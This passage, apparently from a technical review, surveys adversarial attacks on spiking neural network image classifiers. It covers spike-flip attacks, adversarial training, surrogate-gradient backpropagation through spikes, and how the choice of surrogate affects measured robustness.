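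The attack lowered accuracy significantly even with small budgets, while the same number of random changes did much less harm. Flips did the most damage, as one would expect, because a flip attack can make any change that the other two can.

With rate encoding, the first-spike readout withstood add and flip attacks better than the most-spikes readout but was more vulnerable to remove attacks. Bagheri and colleagues attribute its resilience to its likelihood, which counts any output as correct if the correct neuron fires first, while the most-spikes likelihood rewards a single pattern. They suggest that remove attacks do more harm because deleting the right input spikes can stop the correct neuron from firing at all.

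This explanation is more about the likelihood than the readout. A most-spikes readout also accepts many outputs as correct, but the researchers trained the network towards only one of them. They changed the training objective and the attacker's objective along with the readout, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the readout.

Latency encoding was significantly less robust than rate encoding when both used the first-spike readout. The researchers' explanation is that deleting one spike under latency encoding removes a pixel's entire signal. Under their rate encoding, a white pixel sends eight spikes on average over 16 steps, so deleting one removes only about an eighth of its signal.

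The result depends on letting the attacker delete spikes. For latency-coded inputs, Seong and colleagues allow only shifts in time, because flips can break the rule of one spike per input. With 256 pixels and 16 time steps, there are at most 512 ways to shift one spike by one step, compared with 4,096 flips.

Some later findings on timing codes are more favourable. *Membership Privacy Evaluation in Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) reports that Nomura and colleagues found networks using first-spike timing more resistant to white-box attacks than conventional networks, provided that training included a suitable penalty on the timing of output spikes. In *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, a latency-coded network made fewer errors than a rate-coded one under most kinds of image corruption, though it often did worse under Gaussian and shot noise. But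 image corruptions are not attacks, and neither comparison tested deleting individual spikes after encoding.

### Adversarial training

Bagheri and colleagues also tested adversarial training, using the greedy attack to generate the altered spike trains. These experiments used 8 time steps, the most-spikes readout and only the digits 5 and 7. At test time, the attacker could flip spikes at any step.

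| Encoding | Flips in the test | Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 | Standard | 45% |
| Rate | 10 | Adversarial, 10 flips at any step | 87% |
| Latency | 5 | Standard | 34.2% |
| Latency | 5 | Adversarial, 5 flips at the first step only | 60.3% |
| Latency | 5 | Adversarial, 5 flips at any step | 77.5% |

With two classes, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so after standard training the attacked network did worse than chance. Ten flips change about 0.5% of the entries. With latency encoding, accuracy was even lower after five flips.

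Training against flips at the first step alone recovered much of the lost accuracy with an eighth of the evaluations, about 1,280 per training example instead of 10,240. With rate encoding, adversarial training also improved robustness when the attacker's budget differed from the one used in training, and a network trained only on flips resisted remove attacks too. Training with a larger budget gave more robustness but took more computation.

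The 87% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best ten-flip attack. The researchers trained the network to resist the same greedy search they used to test it. A search that considered pairs of changes, or a more direct objective for the most-spikes readout, might lower the figure.

### Larger networks

The attacker can compute the exact likelihood only because the network has no hidden layer. With hidden neurons that fire at random, the attacker would have to sum over every spike pattern those neurons could produce. A hundred hidden neurons running for 8 steps have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible patterns. Bagheri and colleagues leave multi-layer networks to future work.

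A deep network of LIF neurons is deterministic, so the attacker could run it after each flip and compare output spike counts. But many single flips would leave the counts unchanged, giving the search no basis for choosing among them.

The number of network runs would also be a problem. A CIFAR10-DVS sample has 327,680 entries, so a greedy attack with a budget of 800 changes would need up to 262 million runs.

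The accuracy figures also give little indication of how accurate the classifier would be against an attacker who can alter only the image and so cannot choose ten individual spikes to flip.

With gradients, a single backward pass can estimate the effect of changing each entry. Later attacks on deep networks, such as the one in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020), use gradients to decide which spikes to edit.

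## Computing input gradients through spikes

Attacks on deep networks use a gradient instead of the many runs that the greedy search requires. They usually compute it with spatio-temporal backpropagation (STBP), which applies the chain rule across both layers and time steps. *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2017) introduced STBP as a training method. An attacker runs the same computation but keeps the weights fixed and propagates the gradient back to the input.

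### The backward pass

The first step is to unroll the network into a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each time step. Each cell holds one layer's potentials and spikes at one time step. Spikes pass up to the next layer, and leftover potential passes right to the same layer at the next time step. The grid has no loops, so the chain rule works as it does in a conventional network.

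A neuron's potential at step t affects the loss L in two ways, so its gradient has two terms:

∂L/∂Uₜ = ∂L/∂Sₜ · ∂Sₜ/∂Uₜ + ∂L/∂Uₜ₊₁ · ∂Uₜ₊₁/∂Uₜ

*ILIF* (2025), a paper on a modified LIF neuron, calls these the spatial term and the temporal term. The spatial term covers the spike the neuron may send at this step, and the temporal term covers the potential it carries over to the next step. If we ignore the reset, ∂Uₜ₊₁/∂Uₜ is the leak factor β.

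The attacker computes the gradient as follows:

1. Run the network forward with its real spike function, and store every neuron's potential at every step.
2. Compute the loss from the output spikes, and find how it depends on each of them. This gives ∂L/∂Sₜ for the output neurons.
3. Start at the output layer and the last time step, where the temporal term is zero because no later step exists. Work back to the first step using the equation above.
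4. Move down a layer. For a hidden neuron, ∂L/∂Sₜ is the sum, over all the neurons it feeds, of the connection's weight times that neuron's ∂L/∂Uₜ. Repeat down to the first layer.
5. For each pixel, multiply the first layer's ∂L/∂Uₜ by the weights from that pixel and add up the results. With direct encoding, the sum runs over all time steps, because the pixel enters at every step.

The attacker replaces the derivative of the spike function, ∂Sₜ/∂Uₜ, with the surrogate g(Uₜ − θ). A rectangular surrogate of total width a equals 1/a when the potential is within a/2 of the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Poisson encoding requires a further approximation because the encoder is random.

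In the last step, the attacker multiplies ∂L/∂Uₜ by the weight to get the input gradient. Even an input that sent no spike therefore gets a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if it had sent one. Training multiplies ∂L/∂Uₜ by the incoming spike instead, so a weight changes only if a spike arrives, as *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* points out.

Surrogate gradients leave the forward pass exact. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this approach with methods that replace the whole network with a smooth one and follow that network's true gradient. With STBP, the attacker checks every altered input on the real network, so a bad surrogate can make the attack miss adversarial examples but cannot make it report false ones.

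The attacker then uses this gradient in FGSM or PGD. PGD needs a new forward and backward pass for each step because changing the input changes the membrane potentials and therefore the surrogate's values.

### A worked example

Suppose the output layer has two IF neurons, A and B, with threshold 1 and a soft reset. The network runs for four steps and predicts the class with the most spikes. Each neuron receives one pixel directly, with weight 1. A's pixel is 0.6 and B's is 0.4.

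Neuron A fires twice and neuron B fires once, so A wins. Moving the two pixels from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.45 changes neither count, so the true gradient is zero. But moving them further, to 0.48 and 0.52, makes A fire once and B twice, which flips the label.

The table shows the surrogate gradient of each neuron's spike count, ignoring the reset path. With no leak, a small rise in a pixel adds to the potential at every step, so the potential at step t rises t times as much as the pixel. This factor of t counts towards the gradient only if the potential at that step is inside the surrogate's window.

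| Step | A's potential | B's potential | Slope of the potential | A, width 1 | B, width 1 | A and B, width 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 (fires) | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 (fires) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 (fires) | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 10 | 9 | 0 |

A rectangle of width 1 has height 1 and covers potentials from 0.5 to 1.5. Only B's first potential falls outside this range, so the count sensitivities are 10 for A and 9 for B.

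If the loss is B's count minus A's count, its gradient is −10 for A's pixel and +9 for B's, so FGSM lowers A's pixel and raises B's. With a budget of 0.12, the pixels become 0.48 and 0.52, and the attack succeeds. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM moves the pixels in the right direction but the attack fails, as it should, because no change that small flips the label.

A rectangle of width 0.3 covers only potentials from 0.85 to 1.15. None of the eight potentials is in that range, so both sensitivities are zero and FGSM returns the original input. This makes the network look robust at a budget of 0.12 when it is not. PGD fails in the same way if it starts from the original input. A random start may avoid this failure. For example, if A's pixel starts at 0.55, the potential at step 2 is 1.10, which is in the range.

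### What the surrogate gradient means

The example also shows why a surrogate can be useful when the true gradient is zero. The attacker wants to know what a change of 0.12 would do, but the true gradient describes only infinitely small changes. A surrogate of reasonable width accounts for spikes that a larger change could create or remove.

Surrogate gradients have a more formal justification for a single neuron. In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Gygax and Zenke (2024) consider a neuron that fires at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with its potential. If the surrogate has the same shape as the derivative of that probability, it gives the exact derivative of the neuron's expected output. Using a surrogate on a deterministic neuron can thus be interpreted as computing how the expected output of a noisy version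 would change.

Gygax and Zenke found that in deep networks the surrogate gradient is not, in general, the gradient of any loss, although *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* suggests thinking of it as the gradient of a virtual, smoothed one. An attacker following the surrogate gradient is therefore not maximizing a fixed function, and even a very small step can lower the real loss. It helps to measure the real loss after every step and keep the best input found, as APGD does.

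### Vanishing, exploding and mismatched gradients

According to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, a surrogate that is too sharp makes most gradients zero, while one that is too flat produces a mismatch, where the gradient no longer reflects how the loss changes.

**Vanishing gradients.** In the example, the rectangular surrogate of width 0.3 makes the gradient vanish. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures the degree of vanishing at a neuron by the area under the surrogate between −d and d, where d is the neuron's distance from its threshold. The total area is 1, so the measure runs from 0 at the threshold to 1 where the surrogate passes no gradient. At step 2, neuron A is 0.2 above its threshold, so the measure is 0.4 for the rectangle of width 1 and 1 for the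 rectangle of width 0.3. For the true derivative, it is 1 everywhere except at the threshold.

Vanishing gradients are a bigger problem in deeper networks, because a path from the loss to a pixel contributes only if every neuron on it is inside the window. If each neuron independently has a one in five chance of being inside the window, a path through five layers contributes about once in 3,000 times. A large network has many paths, but sometimes none of them contributes.

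*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* reports how often the input gradient was all zero at the start of an attack with a rectangular surrogate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this happened for 436 of 500 inputs when the network was trained with a mean squared error loss, and for 471 when it was trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the counts were 103 and 105. An attack that only follows gradients cannot start on these inputs, so the paper's attack makes random changes until a gradient appears. A wider surrogate window also helps, but according to the paper, too wide a window makes the gradient inaccurate.

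The true spike derivative is infinite at the threshold, and Wu and colleagues note that it can make gradients explode as well as vanish. A narrow surrogate has a milder version of the same problem. The rectangle of width 0.3 has height 3.33, so ten layers multiply the gradient by about 170,000 along a path that stays inside the window, before counting the weights. With a width of 2 and a height of 0.5, the factor is about 1/1,000.

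The gradient's overall size matters less for attacks than for training, because FGSM and PGD use only its sign. If every gradient were 1,000 times too large, the attack would take the same steps. With a narrow surrogate, however, the few surviving paths can outweigh everything else and determine the sign.

A surrogate can be too wide. Suppose we add a third neuron, C, whose spikes also count for the correct class. C receives 0.1 at every step and never fires. One pixel feeds both B and C, and raising it by 0.12 raises B's input by 0.12 and C's by 0.144. B then fires twice instead of once, while C's potential reaches only 0.976 and C still doesn't fire, so the attacker should raise the pixel.

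A rectangle of width 3 covers every potential in this example and has height 1/3. It gives B a sensitivity of 3.33 to the pixel and C a sensitivity of 4. By this estimate, raising the pixel helps the correct class more than the wrong one, so the attacker lowers the pixel. With a width of 1, B's sensitivity is 9 and C's is zero, so the attacker raises the pixel.

The right surrogate width depends on where the membrane potentials lie. *MPD-SGR* (2025) attributes the size of the gradient mainly to how the distribution of potentials interacts with the surrogate. Its proposed defence trains the network to change that distribution. This can make the network less sensitive to real changes in the input, but it could also weaken the gradient available to an attacker who uses the training surrogate.

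The gradient should shrink somewhat over time in a leaky neuron, because the potential retains less of an input at each step. With β = 0.5, less than 1% of an input at step 1 remains in the potential at step 8, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. With a hard reset, the gradient between the potentials before and after a spike is zero if we ignore the reset path. An IF neuron with a soft reset has no such leak, so its gradient does not decay over time.

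These errors can noticeably affect measured robustness. Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using APGD with 100 iterations and a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded 75.4% of the time when it used STBP with the training surrogate, and 84.1% of the time when it used a surrogate that adjusts its width for each neuron, time step and input. The network and attack algorithm were the same, so the difference came entirely from the backward pass.

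### Whether to include the reset

The example ignored the fact that a spike lowers the neuron's later potential. With a soft reset, the full derivative is

∂Uₜ₊₁/∂Uₜ = β − θ·g(Uₜ − θ)

The second part is the path through the reset. A higher potential makes a spike more likely at the current step, and a spike subtracts θ from the potential at the next step. The attacker can include this path in the gradient or block it by treating the reset as a constant in the backward pass.

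In the two-neuron example with a width of 1, β, θ and the surrogate's height are all 1, so the link to the next step is zero whenever the potential is inside the window. Including the reset reduces the sensitivities from 10 and 9 to 4 and 4. These are better estimates because each neuron gains one spike for every 0.25 added to its pixel, an average slope of 4. Blocking the reset path overstated the slope because it counted the same extra potential again after the reset had removed it. The signs are correct in both cases, so FGSM changes the input in the same way.

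Including the reset can give the gradient the wrong sign if the surrogate is badly scaled. If we raise the height to 3 and keep the width at 1, the link becomes 1 − 3 = −2. The slopes of A's potential over the four steps are then 1, −1, 3 and −5, and the sensitivity of its count is −6. FGSM would therefore raise A's pixel when it should lower it. With the reset path blocked, the same surrogate gives 30, which is far too large but has the right sign.

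The equations of Wu and colleagues include the reset, but many later methods leave it out. *General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* (2026) blocks it to make training more stable and improve performance. *Temporal Surrogate Back-propagation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Yang, 2020) compared the two choices for neurons with a hard reset. Including the reset helped when training a single neuron at high learning rates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.96% with the reset path and 88.98% without it, and the differences on two digit datasets were just as small. Yang concluded that the extra computation was not worthwhile.

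These results concern training, where the weights can adapt to a slightly wrong gradient over many updates. In an attack, the network is fixed and the gradient alone determines the next step. An evaluator can easily try both options and keep whichever finds more adversarial examples.

### Memory and time

The backward pass needs the potential of every neuron at every step, as Bu and colleagues point out, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. An ordinary forward run can discard each potential once it has computed the next. For example, a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 neurons has 65,536 potentials per step. At 4 bytes each, storing them for the backward pass takes about 1 megabyte per image for four steps and 26 megabytes for 100 steps.

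Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed for 100 attack iterations on a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, using a data-centre graphics processor. STBP took 11.3 seconds and 9.5 gigabytes. The least demanding method they tested, which uses gradients of average firing rates, took 7.7 seconds and 7.2 gigabytes. STBP is therefore practical for a network that runs for a few steps, but early networks often ran for hundreds or thousands of steps.

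### Gradients borrowed from a conventional network

Before STBP attacks became common, researchers tried to avoid differentiating through spikes. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, compared attacks crafted on conventional networks with attacks they called SNN-crafted. To craft the second kind, they copied the spiking network's trained weights into a conventional network of the same shape, gave it the average of the Poisson-encoded input, and ran FGSM on this copy. The attack therefore used the copy's gradient instead of the spiking network's own.

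Using the gradient of a conventional copy can work well when spike counts carry the information. In the two-neuron example, the copy would have a slope of 1 per time step, or 4 over the whole run, which matches the neurons' average slope. This gradient is exact for the copy, which is a different network from the spiking one. If the spiking network was trained directly with leaky neurons, the copy is not guaranteed to behave like it.

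The study used three versions of VGG-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. White-box FGSM with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy as follows:

| Network | Time steps | Clean accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | none | 89.5% | 27.8 |
| Spiking, converted | 2,000 | 85.6% | 43.5 |
| Spiking, trained directly | 70 | 87.1% | 35.5 |

The researchers also trained a second copy of each network from a different starting point and used it to craft transfer attacks. They concluded that attacks crafted from spiking networks were much stronger than those crafted from conventional networks. In one comparison, they ran a targeted, multi-step version of FGSM against the directly trained network. At a budget of 8/255, which most later work uses, both kinds of attack reduced accuracy by 6%. At 64/255, attacks crafted on a conventional network reduced it by 22%, and those crafted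 on an SNN by 50%.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) used surrogate gradients. They backpropagated through the spiking network to the first layer's potentials, summed the gradient over time, and passed it through the first layer's weights to the image. The table gives the accuracy after transfer attacks with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, using a smaller network called VGG5.

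| Network used to craft the attack | Conventional target | Directly trained spiking target |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| Spiking, converted | 31.7% | 43.6% |
| Spiking, trained directly | 13.8% | 17.0% |

This time, attacks crafted on the conventional network were the strongest, even against a spiking target. The two studies used different architectures and training methods as well as different gradients, so we cannot attribute the reversal to the gradient alone. Transfer results are also weak evidence of how well a gradient works for attacking its own network. When Sharmin and colleagues attacked the directly trained network with its own surrogate gradient, its accuracy fell to 3.8%, lower than under any of the transfer attacks.

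*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* criticises the 2019 method for discarding timing information. A conventional copy receives only the average input, so its gradient cannot show that a spike at step 2 matters more than one at step 7. The method also needs an image to start from, so event-camera data would first have to be converted into one. STBP gives a separate gradient for each input entry at each time step, which an attacker needs in order to choose individual spikes to add or delete.

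## Choosing the surrogate gradient for the attack

An attacker who uses STBP can choose any surrogate, not only the one used in training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks trained well with surrogates of quite different shapes, but in their own tests of attacks, the choice of surrogate could determine whether an attack succeeded.

### Seven surrogate shapes

The table lists the seven surrogate functions that Xu and colleagues compared. The distance d is |U − θ|, the gap between a neuron's potential and its threshold. The last column shows each surrogate's value at d = 1 as a fraction of its peak. If the threshold is 1, a neuron with zero potential is at this distance.

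| Surrogate | Value at distance d | Share of peak left at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | 1/α if d < α/2, otherwise 0 | 0% if α is 2 or less |
| Piecewise linear | max(0, θ − d) | 0% if θ = 1 |
| Gaussian | e^(−d²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) | 14% if σ = 0.5, 61% if σ = 1 |
| Arctangent | 1 / (1 + π²d²) | 9% |
| Piecewise exponential | e^(−βd) / α | 5% if β = 3, 37% if β = 1 |
| Fast sigmoid | 1 / (1 + (1 + d)²) | 40% |
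| Sigmoid | e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))² | 79% |

Two formulas in the paper appear to contain misprints, so the table uses the standard forms, in which the piecewise linear function is centred on the threshold and the exponential falls with distance from it. The paper calls the Gaussian "erfc", after the complementary error function, whose derivative has this shape.

A surrogate's height usually matters little, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. The attack depends instead on how much weight the surrogate gives to neurons far from the threshold compared with those near it.

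### Attacks on undefended networks

Xu and colleagues attacked each network with APGD, changing only the surrogate. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 2,000 from ImageNet. All the networks used direct encoding. The table gives success rates at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). SEW ResNet-18 is a version of ResNet-18 with shortcut connections designed for spikes.

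| Surrogate | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Directly trained VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Spiking ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian | 93.1% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 99.1% |
| Piecewise linear | 93.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 99.5% |
| Rectangular | 90.2% | 75.1% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| Sigmoid | 41.7% | 78.8% | 64.3% | 99.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8% | 19.6% | 85.9% | 100.0% |
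| Fast sigmoid | 83.5% | 17.4% | 83.0% | 99.3% |

On the directly trained VGG-16, the attack success rate ranged from 17.4% to 94.6% depending on the surrogate gradient. An evaluator who used only the fast sigmoid would have concluded that the network withstands more than four in five attacks.

If the success rate hardly rises with a larger budget, the attack is probably following a bad gradient, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does and many more. On the CIFAR-100 version of the same network, attacks using the fast sigmoid succeeded 17.8% of the time at a budget of 0.0062 and 19.7% at 0.031, while attacks using the arctangent went from 61.8% to 99.0%.

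No surrogate was best everywhere. The arctangent was the safest choice on the CIFAR networks, while the piecewise exponential was the best on ImageNet but one of the worst on both VGG-16 networks. The difference on ImageNet is clearer at a budget of 0.0062, where the piecewise exponential succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the arctangent and 35.1% for the rectangle.

The surrogate's width probably explains part of the pattern. The sigmoid gives a neuron with zero membrane potential 79% of the weight of one at the threshold, so neurons that no permitted perturbation could make fire can determine the gradient's sign. But width can't explain all of it, because the fast sigmoid worked well on the converted VGG-16 and on SEW ResNet-18. The number of time steps may also matter. Surrogate errors had 20 steps to accumulate in the directly trained VGG-16, but only four in SEW ResNet-18.

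### Networks trained to resist attacks

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained with four methods intended to improve robustness:

- HIRE adds crafted noise to the input and updates it partway through each run.
- TIC uses a training loss that controls how information is spread over the time steps.
- FAT is adversarial training that stops each attack soon after the label flips.
- DM is adversarial training with extra images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

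The success rates are for APGD with 40 iterations and a budget of 0.031.

| Method | Data | Clean accuracy | Weakest surrogate | Strongest surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 31.3% (piecewise exponential) | 98.5% (HIRE's training surrogate) |
| HIRE | CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 26.2% (piecewise exponential) | 95.9% (piecewise linear) |
| TIC | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 99.7% (fast sigmoid) | 100.0% (all others) |
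| TIC | CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 99.1% (fast sigmoid) | 100.0% (four surrogates) |
| FAT | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 54.6% (piecewise exponential) | 73.2% (sigmoid) |
| FAT | CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 82.2% (fast sigmoid) | 90.6% (piecewise linear, Gaussian) |
| DM | CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | 34.1% (fast sigmoid) | 56.0% (rectangular) |
| DM | CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 44.8% (fast sigmoid) | 64.3% (arctangent) |

HIRE shows why attacking with the training surrogate is not enough. On CIFAR-10, that surrogate was the strongest of the eight tested. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded only 68.0% of the time, so almost a third of the images seemed to withstand the attack, compared with only about 4% when the attack used the piecewise linear surrogate.

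The DM networks have some real resistance, since even the strongest surrogate failed on 44% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. This resistance comes with low clean accuracy, so the network classifies roughly 29% of all images correctly under attack.

A better attack algorithm doesn't make up for a poor surrogate. On the CIFAR-10 DM network, APGD with the fast sigmoid succeeded 34.1% of the time, compared with 38.7% for plain PGD with the rectangle.

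### Using several surrogates

An evaluator who doesn't know which surrogate will work can run the whole attack once with each and count an image as successfully attacked if any run fools the network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) proposes this approach and notes that earlier robustness studies had attacked only with the training surrogate. The paper tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with SNN-RAT, a published adversarial training method for spiking networks, against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 21.2% when the attack used only the training surrogate and 13.5% under the combined attack.

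*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) uses the same approach with 16 settings of the piecewise linear, exponential and rectangular surrogates, plus three other approximations, one of which treats the derivative of every spike as 1. The paper also reports that the attack fools different test images depending on the surrogate. Combining surrogates can therefore beat the best single one, but trying all 19 options takes about 19 times as much computation as trying one.

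Xu and colleagues' own attack, Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE), can switch surrogates within a single run. Earlier versions of the paper called it Auto-SAGA. They designed it to fool several models at once, but its choice of surrogate also works on a single spiking network. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the current input and store the potentials.
2. Do one backward pass with each surrogate. Each gradient gives a candidate for the next input.
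3. Run the network on all the candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.

With seven surrogates, each attack step takes seven forward and seven backward passes instead of one of each. The comparison in step 3 uses the real network, so a surrogate that gives a bad gradient is usually not chosen.

The comparison can fail if the steps are too small. In the earlier two-neuron example, suppose the candidate surrogates are rectangles of width 0.3 and 1. With a step of 0.12, the narrow rectangle leaves the input unchanged and the wide one flips the label, so MDSE keeps the wide one. With a step of 0.05, neither candidate changes a spike count, so the losses tie and MDSE cannot identify the wide rectangle as the better surrogate. Ties should be rarer in a large network, where even a small step usually changes some spikes.

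Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of mixing surrogates only on pairs of networks, where an attack succeeds if both networks misclassify the image. On the DM and FAT networks for CIFAR-10, MDSE succeeded 23.2% of the time with the arctangent alone, 28.4% with four surrogates, 27.6% with five and 29.7% with seven. On the FAT and HIRE networks, using several surrogates raised success from 22.6% to 47.1%. Across all CIFAR-100 pairs, the gain was between 1.0 and 6.4 percentage points.

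These figures don't show how much mixing helps on one network. The two networks in a pair may need different surrogates, so part of the gain could come from giving each network the one that suits it.

### A surrogate fitted to the network

Trying many surrogates takes a lot of computation. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* instead proposes the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), a Gaussian whose width is the measured spread of the network's membrane potentials.

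**1. Replace the slope with a difference.** Because the true slope is zero almost everywhere, the paper compares the spikes at two potentials on either side of U:

G = z · [S(U + δz) − S(U − δz)] / (2δ)

The surrogate gradient G estimates the derivative of the spike function S, which is 1 if the membrane potential reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. It compares S at two potentials, u + δz and u − δz, where u is the neuron's current potential, z is a random number, and δ sets the typical size of the change. If the threshold lies between the two potentials, G is |z|/(2δ). Otherwise, G is zero.

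**2. Average over z.** A single random z gives a noisy estimate, so the surrogate is the average of G. If z has a symmetric distribution with density λ, the average is

g(U) = ∫ (z/δ) · λ(z) dz, with z running from |U − θ|/δ to infinity

Only changes large enough to reach the threshold contribute.

The third step is to choose the distribution of z and the value of δ. The paper assumes that the potentials are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It also assumes that the attack leaves this distribution roughly unchanged, because a large change in firing rates would alter the device's power use and could expose the attack. The changed potential U + δz then has the same mean and standard deviation, so z has mean (μ − U)/δ and standard deviation σ/δ. The estimation method needs z to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which requires δ = σ and U close to μ.

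**4. Solve the integral.** With a standard normal z, the result is exactly a Gaussian:

g(U) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(U − θ)² / (2σ²))

The surrogate is wide when the membrane potentials are widely spread, so that it still covers many of them, and it can be narrower and more precise when they lie close together. The attacker measures their spread, σ, separately for each channel of a layer, using the potentials from the forward pass.

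**5. Shifting the Gaussian to the right.** Neurons fire on far fewer than half of the time steps, so most potentials are below the threshold θ. With the Gaussian centred on θ, most of the gradient comes from these potentials, and the attack would mostly make silent neurons fire and miss spikes that it could remove. The paper moves the centre to θ + 0.5σ to give more weight to potentials above the threshold.

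In the two-neuron example, if we treat the neurons as one channel, their eight potentials have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the centre moves from 1 to about 1.17. This shift changes the values at potentials of 0.8 and 1.2 from 1.00 each to 0.66 and 1.20. The sensitivities of the two spike counts, which were both zero with the rectangle of width 0.3, are now about 8.4 and 6.1, so FGSM moves both pixels in the right direction and succeeds with a budget of 0.12.

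Several of the assumptions are rough. The networks in the paper use a hard reset, which discards a neuron's potential after each spike, so a normal distribution is unlikely to fit exactly. The requirement that U be close to μ fails where the surrogate matters most. For example, if the potentials are normal and neurons fire 10% of the time, the threshold is about 1.3σ above the mean. The paper acknowledges this problem. The shift partly compensates for it but does not follow from the derivation.

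The derivation also does not account for the perturbation budget. It treats the changed potential as a new draw from the same distribution, so the typical change is about σ no matter how little the attacker is allowed to alter the image. With a small budget, most potentials will move by much less than σ, so the surrogate may be too wide.

### How well PDSG works

PDSG's gains are clearest with FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM succeeded 52.4% of the time with the training surrogate and 79.6% with PDSG. On VGG-11, PDSG raised the success rate from 45.4% to 82.7%. PDSG gave the highest FGSM success rate on all seven combinations of network and input at this budget.

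PDSG was also less sensitive to the neuron's leak. When β rose from 0.25 to 1 in ResNet-18, FGSM's success rate fell from 63.8% to 40.6% with the training surrogate, but only from 82.9% to 78.0% with PDSG.

The next table gives success rates for PGD. It includes two earlier methods: RGA, which uses gradients of average firing rates, and HART, which combines rates with timing.

| Network and input | Budget | Training surrogate | RGA | HART | PDSG |
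|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.7% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 69.6% |
| | 8/255 | 99.8% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 4.2% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| | 8/255 | 28.2% | 46.5% | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Poisson encoding | 2/255 | 8.4% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| | 8/255 | 39.7% | 35.8% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 48.1% | 39.2% |
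| | 8/255 | 98.4% | 85.7% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 81.9% | 78.4% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| | 8/255 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Spiking transformer, ImageNet | 2/255 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 87.4% |
| | 8/255 | 99.9% | 2.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGGSNN, CIFAR10-DVS, integer frames | 2/255 | 9.4% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| | 8/255 | 45.9% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 44.5% |

With PGD and a budget of 8/255, most undefended networks that use direct encoding fail almost completely whichever surrogate the attacker chooses, so PDSG can improve the attack only slightly. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, however, PDSG raised the success rate to 62.2%, from 28.2% with the training surrogate.

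The ImageNet transformer, which classified 84.3% of clean images correctly, looked almost perfectly robust against RGA, but PDSG fooled it every time. This is strong evidence that RGA fails on this network. It is only weak evidence for PDSG in particular, because attacks using the training surrogate also succeeded 99.9% of the time.

PDSG was not always the best method. HART beat it on the network with Poisson encoding at both budgets. At 2/255, HART and the training surrogate both beat it on VGG-11, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. PDSG's surrogate may be too wide for small changes, which would explain these losses, although PDSG was still the best on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with direct encoding. On CIFAR10-DVS, all the methods except RGA performed about equally well.

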